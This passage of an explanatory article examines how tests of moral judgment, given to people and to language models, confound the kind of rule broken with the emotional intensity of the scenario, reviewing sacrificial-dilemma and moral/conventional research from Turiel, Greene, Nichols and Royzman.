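# Kind of rule and emotional intensity in tests of moral judgment

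## What are the kind of rule and the emotional intensity of a scenario, and how do tests mix them?

A test of moral judgment is a set of short scenarios, each followed by a question such as how wrong an act is, whether it is permissible, or how much blame the agent deserves. Psychologists have given such tests to children and adults for decades, and researchers in artificial intelligence now give similar ones to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most of the conclusions come from comparing answers to scenarios in which someone breaks one kind of rule with answers to scenarios in which someone breaks another. Researchers take a difference in the answers as a sign that people, or models, treat the two kinds of rule differently. This inference is valid only if the two sets of scenarios are alike in other respects, and often they are not.

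Suppose one scenario describes a father who beats his small daughter with a belt for spilling her milk, and another describes a guest who eats rice with his hands at a formal dinner in London. Nearly everyone would call the beating worse. The kind of rule could explain this, since the father breaks a rule against hurting people and the guest breaks a rule of table manners. But the beating is also more upsetting to read about, has graver consequences, and is less familiar to most readers. Any of these differences could produce the gap in the answers, alone or with the others. When a result is attributed to one difference between scenarios, another difference that could have produced it is called a confound.

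### The kind of rule

Philosophers use "deontic" to mean concerning obligation, prohibition and permission. The deontic category of a scenario is the kind of rule that the act in it breaks. Researchers use different lists of kinds, and three ways of coding them are common.

One coding, the moral/conventional distinction, separates moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces it to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s set out to show that young children do not treat all rules alike. His typical moral violation was one child hitting another, and his typical conventional violation was a child wearing pyjamas to school. After each story he asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another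 time. An act counts as moral for a child who judges it wrong regardless of authority and wrong elsewhere too, and as conventional for a child who judges it wrong only because a local rule or custom forbids it.

The category can therefore come either from the experimenter, who picks what look like clear cases, or from the respondent's answers. The two nearly always agree for hitting and pyjamas, but they can differ. In 1991 Turiel and two colleagues questioned American high school and college students about incest. A substantial number called it wrong in every country and whatever the law, which is the moral pattern of answers. Yet these students typically did not appeal to harm, justice or rights, which Turiel's definition of morality requires. He and his colleagues decided not to classify the judgments as moral, though a different team could have classified the same answers as moral.

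Coding by moral domain sorts violations by the value they offend. The usual list of values comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, and includes harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers acts that people find unclean, unnatural or contaminating. In one of Haidt's scenarios, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. This offends purity but doesn't appear to harm anyone. Studies that use this coding often compare harm with purity, and treat both as moral violations.

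The remaining coding classifies scenarios by how a harm comes about. It is used mainly in research on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one, and most people approve of the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path, and most people disapprove of this. Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, based a coding rule on this contrast. Two independent coders judged, for each of his team's moral dilemmas, whether (1) the act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, (2) the harm would fall on a particular person or group, and (3) the harm would come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone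 else. Dilemmas that met the first two criteria but not the third were "personal". All the rest were "impersonal", a mixed class that included the trolley dilemma, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy likely to cause more deaths than its alternatives.

Results under one of these codings do not automatically carry over to another. Keeping the lost wallet and pushing the man off the footbridge are both moral violations in Turiel's scheme, since one takes a person's property and the other kills someone. By domain, the wallet case is most naturally a matter of fairness and the footbridge case a matter of harm. Greene's scheme codes the wallet case as impersonal and the footbridge case as personal. So a finding that people treat moral and conventional violations differently does not establish whether they treat personal and impersonal ones differently, because moral violations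 include both kinds.

The question that follows the scenario also varies between tests. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) separates four kinds of answer that researchers have all called moral judgment: evaluations (how bad something is), norm judgments (whether it is permissible or forbidden), judgments of wrongness, and blame. He argues that such different measures keep researchers from generalising across studies. In an experiment he cites, people read about a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Who the thief was affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. This is only one experiment on one imaginary theft, but it is a reason to check whether studies used the same question before comparing their results.

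### Emotional intensity, severity and weirdness

The emotional intensity of a scenario is the strength of the feeling it evokes in human readers. Psychologists often describe feeling along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activating it is, from calm to agitated. An account of a quiet death in old age may be very unpleasant to read but not activating, whereas a chase may be both activating and enjoyable. Malle points out that if affect requires both dimensions, merely evaluating something as bad need not be a feeling; people also seem to judge that an act is bad faster than they can report an emotion about it.

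Researchers usually measure emotional responses to a scenario by asking participants to report them. In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, participants read twelve moral dilemmas and rated each for valence, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), and for arousal, from 1 (very calm) to 9 (very excited). They separately judged whether the proposed act was appropriate or inappropriate. Other researchers ask about particular emotions. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, twenty students reported on seven-point scales how angry, happy, fearful, sad and disgusted each short story made them feel, and separately rated how immoral and how wrong it was. Distinguishing between emotions matters because two equally intense stories may provoke different ones, such as anger and disgust.

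Severity is how bad people judge the act or its outcome to be. It often rises with emotional intensity, but neither is a reliable measure of the other. Voting for a policy that will cause deaths has a far worse outcome than kicking a sleeping dog, yet many readers would find the kick harder to read about. So two sets of scenarios matched for severity may still differ in emotional intensity.

Weirdness is how unusual or bizarre an act seems. It is separate from wrongness, since a man who walks backwards to work every day does nothing wrong, and lying to an employer about being ill is wrong but ordinary. The family that eats its dog scores high on both weirdness and disgust, so a reader who condemns the meal may be reacting to either. Researchers measure weirdness by asking how strange or uncommon an act is, or indirectly, through familiarity.

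Some collections rate these properties on separate scales. For *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, 25 adults in Tehran read a standard set of 150 everyday vignettes, which comes with thirteen rating scales, including emotional intensity, harm, violation of social norms, frequency, familiarity and moral appropriateness. For *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, by Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2,716 people rated 2,941 photographs for valence, arousal, moral wrongness and relevance to five moral values. Separate scales let a researcher measure how strongly two properties are correlated, but they don't make the properties vary independently, so a set with excellent ratings can still contain no calm scenarios about violence.

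The ratings also depend on who gives them. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues used a scenario about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought this was a serious transgression, while participants in Chicago did not think it was wrong at all. Severity scores from Chicago would be useless for matching scenarios in Bhubaneswar, and there is no obvious reason to expect emotion scores to transfer better.

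In tests of language models, emotional intensity can be defined as the strength of feeling that a text evokes in human readers. Researchers can then test whether a model's answers change with emotional intensity without settling whether the model feels anything. The answers could change even if it feels nothing, because people who write about upsetting acts tend to condemn them, and a model trained on their writing may learn to link distressing words with harsh verdicts. Researchers can also ask the model how upsetting a scenario is, but its answer is just another model output, which might help predict human ratings but cannot replace them. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional wording can matter, since adding pride and adding fear to the same moral situation moved a model's acceptability rating in opposite directions. According to the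 same paper, most tests of moral reasoning in language models assume emotionally neutral conditions.

### How a false effect of the rule arises

A small calculation shows what confounding does to a result. Imagine respondents who pay no attention to the kind of rule. They judge every scenario, or item, by emotional intensity alone:

wrongness = 1 + 0.8 × intensity

A researcher gives them a set of moral items with an average intensity of 5 and a set of etiquette items with an average intensity of 2. The moral items receive an average wrongness rating of 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.0, and the etiquette items receive 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. From this difference of 2.4 points, the researcher concludes that people judge moral violations much more harshly than breaches of etiquette. But we set up this example so that the kind of rule has no effect on the ratings. If the researcher had chosen items so that both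 sets had an average intensity of 3.5, both would have received an average rating of 3.8.

More respondents would not have helped. Suppose the gap between the two sets varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 25 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.2, and with 2,500 it runs from about 2.32 to 2.48. A larger sample reduces the error that comes from which people were asked, but the error here comes from the items, which every respondent reads, so the interval only narrows around the wrong number. Adding items would not help either if the moral cases were still distressing and the etiquette cases still mild.

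The same holds for language models, where the error can also distort a ranking. Two models might respond only to emotional intensity and not distinguish morality from etiquette at all. If the first model's answers rise by 0.8 points for each point of intensity and the second's by 0.4, their gaps on these items are 2.4 and 1.2. On a leaderboard, the first would seem to distinguish morality from etiquette twice as sharply as the second.

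Now take respondents of the opposite kind, who are indifferent to emotion and care only about the rule. They give every moral violation 5.0 and every breach of etiquette 2.6, however upsetting or dull the story. The averages are exactly the same as before. A researcher interested in emotion, who notices that the two sets differ by 3 points of intensity and 2.4 points of wrongness, will conclude that each point of intensity adds 0.8 to wrongness. This time it is emotion that did nothing. Mixtures fit just as well. If *b* is the effect of one point of intensity and *c* the effect of the rule, the averages establish only that

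3*b* + *c* = 2.4

and any pair of values that satisfies the equation will do: 0.8 and 0, 0 and 2.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Even *b* = 1 and *c* = −0.6 fits, which would mean that people were more lenient towards moral violations than towards equally upsetting lapses of manners.

To find out which pair is right, a researcher needs items in which the two factors vary independently. These may be minimal pairs, which are two texts that are identical except for one controlled change. They may also come from a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors, here upsetting and mild moral violations and upsetting and mild breaches of etiquette. The calculation also treats emotion and the kind of rule as competing explanations. If emotion is instead a mediator, meaning that the broken rule causes an emotion that leads to the verdict, the difference of 2.4 points could be a real effect of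 the rule. Whether emotion plays this role is in dispute.

Greene's 2001 experiments are open to the second error, attributing to emotion a difference that a rule may have caused. His coders sorted the dilemmas into personal and impersonal by how the harm comes about, and none of their three questions concerned how upsetting a dilemma was. Greene and his co-authors nevertheless attributed people's different answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to emotion. They also had evidence from brain activity and response times. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and participants who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who rejected it, as if they had to overcome a feeling. But the personal dilemmas also differ from the trolley dilemma in the rule at stake. Someone who believes that one may redirect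 a threat but not create one could reject the push and accept the switch because of that rule alone, even if the push also distressed them. Greene and his co-authors called the division into personal and impersonal a "first cut". In a later reply to critics, Greene described it as independent of his wider theory that automatic emotional responses drive people's disapproval of killing one person to save several, so the theory could be correct even if this way of sorting dilemmas is flawed.

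## Do sacrificial dilemmas separate the rule from the emotion?

Greene and his co-authors considered a rule as the explanation before they settled on emotion. A rule against using people as a means would separate the footbridge case from the trolley case, because the push uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. They rejected this explanation because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five. If nobody were on the loop, the trolley would come round and kill the five anyway, so turning the trolley saves them only by using one person's body to stop it. Most people still approve of turning it. Greene's team concluded that no consistent and readily accessible set of principles fits people's intuitions about such cases. But the loop case counts against only one rule, and people may follow several rules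 at once or a rule they cannot put into words.

### The 2001 experiments and the dual-process theory

Greene's team used 60 dilemmas. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The personal dilemmas included stealing one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. In each of two experiments, nine people judged all 60 dilemmas in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The medial frontal gyrus, posterior cingulate gyrus and angular gyrus, all linked with emotion, were more active during the personal dilemmas. Regions linked with working memory were less active, although one of these differences did not reappear in the second experiment.

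The scans could not show whether the feeling influenced the verdict or only accompanied it, so the team also measured response times. They compared the footbridge dilemma to the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green. If the feeling influences the verdict, it should likewise slow people who approve of the push. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of personal harm than to disapprove of it, but in the impersonal and non-moral dilemmas the two answers did not differ significantly in speed.

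Greene and his colleagues built the dual-process theory of moral judgment on these results. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, and controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian ones. A deontological judgment follows a duty or a right, as when someone refuses to kill one person to save five, and a utilitarian judgment favours whatever does the most good overall. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues reported further scans supporting the view that emotional and "cognitive" processes both matter and sometimes compete.

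### A few dilemmas behind the response times

In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma. When they removed every dilemma in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the proposed act, the pattern of slow approvals of personal harm disappeared.

A made-up example shows how a few items can create such an effect. Suppose ten people judge eight hard dilemmas and two easy ones. On the hard ones, they split evenly between approving and rejecting, and every answer takes 6 seconds. On the easy ones, everyone rejects in 3 seconds. The 40 approvals average 6 seconds, while the 60 rejections average 5 because 20 of them come from the easy dilemmas. Approval looks a second slower overall, although it took no longer than rejection on any single dilemma.

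Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the effect was an artefact of this kind. Several of the personal "dilemmas" described a harm with no compelling utilitarian reason in its favour, and people rejected them quickly. He did not accept the wider conclusion of McGuire and colleagues that the dual-process theory now lacked support, and he offered other evidence:

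- In a 2008 experiment, participants judged high-conflict personal dilemmas, in which the harm has a clear utilitarian rationale and people disagree about it. An extra mental task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones.
- In the 2004 scans, utilitarian judgments of difficult personal dilemmas went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control.
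- In three studies, patients with neurological damage that affects emotion made more utilitarian judgments than other people. In one of them, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made about five times as many as the comparison group.
- In another experiment, putting people in a positive mood led to more utilitarian judgments.

The patient and mood studies improve on the original comparison of personal with impersonal dilemmas because they hold the rule constant. When a patient and a healthy person answer the same dilemma differently, the rule alone cannot explain the difference. These studies are therefore evidence that emotion influences judgments of personal harm, provided that the damage or the mood did not alter something else. They do not establish how much of the gap between responses to the footbridge and trolley dilemmas is due to emotion. The experiment with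 the extra task is weaker evidence of emotion's influence. It indicates that utilitarian judgments take effort, but a deontological judgment could be effortless because the person is applying a familiar rule.

Greene pointed out that a single system could also, in principle, produce the same verdicts by weighting and combining his three criteria for a personal harm and a utilitarian principle. Such a system would behave like the imaginary respondents who care only about the rule.

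It was also unclear why utilitarian judgments do not take longer if they need more control. When Greene's group divided the participants in the 2008 experiment by how often they gave utilitarian answers, those who rarely gave them were slower when they did. Those who often gave them were faster at utilitarian judgments than at others, as long as they had no extra task. Averaging over both groups could hide this difference. The explanation is plausible, but it came from a follow-up analysis, and Greene left it for future research.

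### Matched pairs

A better remedy for badly matched dilemmas is to write them in pairs. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used 24 scenarios from an earlier study by Moore, each with a personal and an impersonal ending of nearly the same length. No participant read both endings of a scenario. In one scenario, the crew of a damaged submarine will suffocate unless someone opens a hatch that will crush an unconscious crewmate. You shove the hatch open in the personal version and release it with an emergency switch in the impersonal one.

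In a reanalysis of the earlier data with dilemmas as the unit of analysis, people still approved less often of personal killing than of impersonal killing (F(1, 46) = 5.45, p = .02), and 20 of the 24 scenarios showed a difference in the expected direction. Moore and colleagues then gave the same dilemmas to 35 students at Princeton and 41 at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Averaged across the kinds of dilemma, their published figures show that the Princeton students approved of about 55% of the personal killings and 65% of the impersonal ones, and the Hong Kong students about 44% and 56%. So when the rest of the story stays roughly the same, the gap is some 10 to 13 percentage points, which is modest compared with the original contrast, in which most people approve of the switch and most disapprove of the push. Whether the victim would have died anyway affected the verdicts in this experiment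 more than whether the killing was personal.

Moore and colleagues also looked for the slow approvals again, with a finer method. Response times cluster around a typical value and then trail off in a long tail of slow answers. The ex-Gaussian method describes such a distribution as the sum of two parts, a normal distribution with mean μ and an exponential one with mean τ, so that

average response time = μ + τ

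A larger τ means a longer tail, and earlier research had linked τ with the effort of resolving a conflict. Moore and colleagues obtained these estimates in milliseconds:

| Sample and type of killing | τ for approval | τ for disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data, personal | 1,925 | 1,502 |
| Earlier data, impersonal | 917 | 1,022 |
| Princeton, personal | 1,875 | 1,531 |
| Princeton, impersonal | 1,030 | 1,279 |
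| Hong Kong, personal | 2,214 | 1,977 |
| Hong Kong, impersonal | 1,465 | 1,550 |

Response times had a longer tail when people approved of a personal killing than when they disapproved in all three samples, although in Hong Kong the difference was only a trend (p = .074, one-tailed). The typical response time, μ, hardly depended on the answer. This restores some support for the idea that people who approve of a personal killing overcome a conflict. But the conflict may not be between feeling and reasoning, since a person torn between two principles might also hesitate.

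The pairs also differed in more than how direct the killing was. In another scenario, a rowing boat cannot hold all three children who have fallen into icy water. In the personal version, you throw a large child back into the water to die so that you can rescue another. In the impersonal version, you row away from the third child and leave him to die. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die has a reason to judge these differently, however they feel about them. Across the whole set, the victim's death was a means of saving the others in all the personal versions, but a side effect in some of the impersonal ones. The matching removed differences in length and setting, but the rule at stake still varied partly with the directness of the harm.

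### Is it the content of the judgment or its intuitiveness?

A different objection applies even to perfectly matched pairs of sacrificial dilemmas. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2011) argued in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* that earlier scanning studies had failed to separate a judgment's content (whether it is utilitarian or deontological) from its intuitiveness (whether most people find it immediately compelling). In the footbridge dilemma, the deontological judgment is also the intuitive one, so a difference in brain activity between the two answers could reflect either property.

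The two properties come apart in other situations. Suppose a small lie would spare someone great distress. A strict duty of honesty forbids the lie, but many people would find it obvious that one should tell it. Adding this case to the footbridge fills all four combinations:

| | Intuitive | Counterintuitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Deontological** | Refusing to push the stranger | Refusing to tell the kind lie |
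| **Utilitarian** | Telling the kind lie | Pushing the stranger |

Kahane and colleagues scanned people while they judged dilemmas of both types. Counterintuitive judgments, whether deontological or utilitarian, were more difficult and were associated with activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign of emotional conflict. The brain activity associated with intuitiveness overlapped considerably between the two types of dilemma when the researchers held content constant, but the activity associated with content overlapped little or not at all when they held intuitiveness constant. They concluded that most of the neural differences previously attributed to deontological and utilitarian judgment are differences between intuitive and counterintuitive judgment.

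Greene and two co-authors replied in defence of the original generalisation, which they stated as a comparison: when utilitarian and deontological considerations conflict, the deontological judgment is more intuitive than the utilitarian one. The dispute therefore depends on cases like the kind lie, where the two considerations conflict. The generalisation fails there if people's immediate reaction is to tell the lie and they see a reason against it only on reflection. It holds if their immediate reaction is that lying is wrong and they approve of the lie only on reflection. Most people end up approving of the lie, but this is compatible with both possibilities, so counting final verdicts cannot show which judgment is more intuitive.

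Kahane and colleagues' objection matters for the confound between rule and emotion even if Greene is right about the lie. Sacrificial dilemmas cover only half of the combinations of rule and first reaction. If refusing to push the stranger feels different from agreeing to push him, the difference may come from the kind of rule, or only from whether the judgment goes against a strong first reaction. A researcher who uses only sacrificial dilemmas cannot tell which.

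### Varying one feature at a time

The personal/impersonal distinction combines several features, and some researchers have separated them. Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues, in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*, started from two traditional principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that it takes more to justify doing harm than allowing it. The doctrine of double effect holds that it takes more to justify a harm intended as an end or a means than one foreseen as a side effect. The push on the footbridge violates both principles, while turning the trolley onto the side track violates only the first.

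In a factorial design with 24 moral scenarios, all about killing or letting die, the researchers varied:

- the choice on offer, which was between two harmful acts with different death tolls, between acting and not acting with equal death tolls, or between acting and not acting when acting would kill fewer people;
- whether the harm was a means or a side effect;
- whether the language was colourful or plain.

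Another twelve scenarios with the same structure were about damage to possessions. In one, the owner of a field of wildflowers could burn two acres as a firebreak to save five. Twenty-four people read the scenarios in a scanner and said whether each act was wrong and whether they would do it.

Participants said they would act only 9% of the time when acting would merely change who died, and 31% of the time when it would save lives on balance. Compared with the scenarios about possessions, a choice between acting and not acting with equal death tolls went with more activity in brain regions associated with cognition and less in regions associated with emotion. Harm as a means showed the opposite pattern. The scans therefore did not fit a simple link between duty and emotion. Schaich Borg and colleagues suggested that reasoning may support the reluctance to act, whereas emotion supports the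 reluctance to use someone as a means. Almost all the participants could explain their reluctance to act in terms of doing and allowing, but when they tried to justify their aversion to using someone as a means, they often said things like "I don't know, it's just not right!"

Several details weaken the inference from brain activity to verdicts driven by emotion. The scenarios that produced more emotional activity did not produce more judgments of wrongness, and the researchers found no significant correlation between brain activity and answers. The classification of brain regions is also unsettled. Greene's team had counted the angular gyrus among the areas associated with emotion, whereas Schaich Borg and colleagues treated activity there as cognitive, though the two teams did not pick out exactly the same part of it. Schaich Borg's study also used a lenient statistical threshold and did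 not correct for the number of comparisons across the brain.

Its variation in language is more informative here, because a colourful scenario and a plain one can involve the same rule. Schaich Borg and colleagues varied the language because they suspected that Greene's personal dilemmas used more colourful wording than his impersonal ones. They described the effects on people's answers as modest, but their published percentages show that wording changed the answers about as much as the rule did. Averaged over the moral scenarios, participants called the act wrong 64% of the time in plain language and 72% in colourful language, compared with 63% when the harm was a side effect and 72% when it was a means. In the scenarios where acting would save lives on balance, the wording made more difference (65% against 84%) than whether the harm was a means (73% against 76%).

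These figures are rough because they come from only 24 participants and two scenarios in each cell. Trained evaluators checked that each scenario matched its intended description, but this check can't replace asking readers how strongly they felt. Still, if a researcher had written all the scenarios about means in vivid prose and all the others in plain prose, the rule would have appeared to have a large effect, and about half of that effect would have come from the prose.

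Greene's group also looked for a narrower feature than "personal". Other researchers had proposed physical contact, directness, intention, or whether the agent acts on the victim or on the threat. In 2009, the group proposed intention combined with "personal force", which is force that the agent's own muscles generate and apply to the victim. Pushing someone with one's hands involves personal force, while killing him with a switch or a gun does not. On this account, neither using a victim nor using muscle is enough alone to explain the reaction to the footbridge case, so a test that varied only one of them could miss the effect.

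### How arousing are the dilemmas?

None of these comparisons included readers' ratings of how each dilemma made them feel. In 2014, a team of psychologists in Spain published a revised set of dilemmas with such ratings. They reworked Moore's scenarios into 23 pairs and varied four factors: whether the agent is directly involved in producing the harm, whether the agent is among those saved, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the death is a means or a side effect. They called the first factor personal force, using the term more broadly than Greene does.

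They also standardised the writing. Every dilemma in the set is about killing, since a theft may seem trivial by comparison. They shortened the texts and made the opening sentences of each pair almost identical. They used both "kill" and "save" to describe the act and left both words out of the final question, because emphasising either one shifts people's answers. They removed promises that nobody would find out, and background that made a victim seem to deserve his fate. In one of the older dilemmas, for instance, the man you may push into a nuclear reactor is the foreman of a plant that you suspect of neglecting safety.

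Sixty-two Spanish students rated how arousing and how pleasant or unpleasant each dilemma was, on seven-point scales. A separate group of 43 students said whether they would carry out the act, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). The average ratings were:

| Factor | Version | Arousal | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's involvement | Personal | 5.92 | 4.07 |
| | Impersonal | 5.83 | 4.72 |
| Who benefits | Agent and others | 6.02 | 4.51 |
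| | Others only | 5.70 | 4.28 |
| Victim's fate | Would have survived | No significant difference | 4.15 |
| | Would have died anyway | No significant difference | 4.63 |
| Role of the death | Means | No significant difference | 4.24 |
| | Side effect | No significant difference | 4.55 |

Personal dilemmas were more arousing than impersonal ones, as Greene's hypothesis predicts, and slightly more unpleasant (1.91 against 2.05 on a scale where 1 is very negative). But arousal was only 0.09 points higher, while willingness to act was 0.65 points lower. If arousal alone produced the difference in willingness, each point of arousal would have to lower willingness by about 7 points, more than the length of the scale. The second factor, whether the agent's own life was at stake, makes this explanation even less likely. Dilemmas that put the agent's life at stake were 0.32 points more arousing,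 so at that rate willingness should have dropped by more than 2 points, but it rose by 0.23. The other two factors changed people's answers without a significant overall difference in arousal.

The data also fit the idea that personal involvement and intention interact. In the personal dilemmas, students were less willing to kill someone as a means (3.81) than as a side effect (4.33). In the impersonal ones, the difference was small and not significant (4.66 and 4.77). Deontological answers were no faster than utilitarian ones. Answers near either end of the scale were the quickest.

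The same study also provides evidence of a link with emotion. Across the 46 dilemmas, arousal ratings from one group of students accounted for about 34% of the variance in the other group's answers, and people were less willing to act in the more arousing dilemmas. This is a correlation, and the dilemmas also differed in other ways, so the more arousing ones may simply have involved more objectionable acts. A defender of the dual-process theory could also reply that the ratings measured the wrong feeling. The theory attributes disapproval of the push to a reaction against the act itself, whereas a reader's arousal may come from the sinking boat, the burning building or the threat to his own life. Separate ratings of the situation and the proposed act would help to test this reply.

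The dilemma studies make both simple explanations unlikely. The patients' answers are hard to explain by the rule alone, and general arousal cannot explain the effects of the victim's fate or the role of the death in the Spanish ratings. The studies do not provide a reliable estimate of how much each factor contributes. Average arousal for every type of dilemma in the Spanish set was between 5.58 and 6.24 out of 7, so even the calmest type was upsetting. To find out whether the rule has the same effect when feelings are mild, researchers need scenarios in which nobody is about to die.

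## Do moral and conventional violations differ in kind or in how upsetting they are?

Elliot Turiel's stories, in which one child pushes another off a swing or a pupil calls the teacher by her first name, are far milder than any sacrificial dilemma. Turiel used them to challenge his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that young children see every rule as something adults impose and punish people for breaking. Turiel won this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children respond to moral and conventional violations in systematically different ways by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. But the story about the swing is also more upsetting than the story about the name, so the children may have been responding to how upsetting each story was and not to the kind of rule broken.

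### The moral/conventional task

Psychologists call Turiel's procedure the moral/conventional task. As Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) explain in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, researchers ask whether an act would still be wrong with permission (authority), whether it would be wrong elsewhere (generality), how serious it is and why it is wrong. People typically say that hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property would be wrong even with permission and wrong elsewhere, which is the moral pattern. They also call these acts serious and mention the victim. People typically say that chewing gum in class or talking without raising a hand would be acceptable with permission or elsewhere, which is the conventional pattern. They call these acts less serious and mention the rule or the need for order. Turiel classified violations by authority and generality, but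 other researchers have also used seriousness.

Hitting a child causes pain, probably on purpose, so it is also more serious and more distressing to read about than wearing pyjamas to school. These differences could produce the usual answers even in someone who does not distinguish between kinds of rule. Such a person might give every act a badness score out of 10, subtract 3 points if the teacher allows it, and call it wrong if the score is still above 2. If hitting starts at 8 and wearing pyjamas at 4, both are wrong without permission. With permission, hitting drops to 5 and is still wrong, while wearing pyjamas drops to 1 and becomes acceptable. The person would appear to treat only the rule against hitting as independent of authority, although permission lowered both scores by the same 3 points.

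According to Turiel's theory, children work out for themselves that hitting is wrong by noticing the victim's pain and connecting it with pain they have felt. On this account, the victim's pain makes the act a moral violation and also makes a story about it upsetting, so the two are hard to separate.

### Disgusting table manners

A violation that provokes a strong feeling but breaks only a rule of etiquette can help separate the effect of emotion from that of the kind of rule. The philosopher Shaun Nichols tested such violations in *Norms with feeling* (2002). In one of his stories, a man at a dinner party spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. Nichols compared disgusting breaches of etiquette with standard moral and conventional violations, such as hitting and wearing pyjamas to school. For the question about authority, he asked whether the spitting would be OK if the hosts had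 said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink.

People judged disgusting breaches more like moral violations than like conventional ones. American children considered the disgusting acts serious, wrong whatever an authority said, and wrong in other places too. College students also considered them serious and wrong regardless of authority, but did not extend the rule to other places. People also justified these judgments differently from their judgments about hitting, citing disgust rather than harm.

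Nichols then gave participants a questionnaire that measures how easily things disgust them. Those with high scores rated the disgusting breaches as more serious, and those with low scores were more likely to say that permission would make the breaches acceptable. This comparison is more informative than the one between stories, because participants differed in their sensitivity to disgust but all read about the same act and the same rule of etiquette.

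Nichols explained his results with a theory of "norms with feeling". People learn rules from parents and others around them. Some of these rules forbid acts that would provoke a strong negative feeling anyway, such as sympathy for a victim or disgust at spit, and people treat those rules as serious and independent of authority. They treat the other rules as conventions. On this account, a feeling is not enough without a rule against the act. But the moral/conventional task would then separate rules backed by feeling from other rules, and the first group includes some table manners.

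Nichols labels this pattern of responses "non-conventional", which leaves open whether the people who gave them regard spitting as immoral. Hindriks and Sauer (2020) argue in *The Mark of the Moral* that people can respond this way without regarding spitting as immoral. They count a norm as moral only if it is justifiable to everyone. Most norms based on disgust fail to meet that standard, so they put these norms in a third domain that is neither moral nor merely conventional.

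### Did anyone at the table suffer?

Nichols assumed that the spitting harmed nobody, but he did not ask his participants. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in their 2009 paper *Unsentimental Ethics* and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% of participants said that it had affected the other guests, and these participants were also more likely to say that the spitting was not permissible even if the host allowed it. The spitting therefore differed from the pyjamas in perceived harm as well as in disgust, so Nichols's comparison had a confound of its own.

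Royzman, Leeman and Baron also doubted the questionnaire result, because people who have just condemned a man for spitting may describe themselves as more easily disgusted than they otherwise would. In another experiment, they gave participants the questionnaire two weeks before the stories. They then asked whether the act would be wrong if there were no social norm against it, or if most people in another country had decided it was OK. Disgust sensitivity no longer predicted the answers, but ratings of how much harm the act did were correlated with them. The 2009 experiments covered sibling incest as well as spitting, and perceived harm was the better predictor for both.

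This is good evidence against Nichols's second experiment, but weaker evidence that feeling plays no part. A questionnaire about disgust in general does not measure how disgusted a person was by Bill. The harm at the dinner table presumably consisted of the guests' own disgust, so a participant who says that the guests were negatively affected may be reporting an emotional effect. Readers' own feelings may also influence their ratings of harm. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, that people presumed taboo acts harmed others even when the description said they were harmless, and that anger predicted this presumption while disgust did not. The same doubt applies to *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link*, in which the connection between disgust and condemnation often disappeared after the researchers accounted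 for perceived harm.

Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, used a different test, with strong feelings on both sides. They reasoned that if feeling gives moral rules their weight, then when two such rules conflict, people should favour the one they feel more strongly about. Their dilemmas set sympathy for a relative against disgust at incest. In one, a woman on a mountain hike has a medical fit that will almost certainly paralyse her. Her medicine has spilled, and the only other way to raise the hormone she needs is to have sex with her twin brother. He refuses, and she is paralysed.

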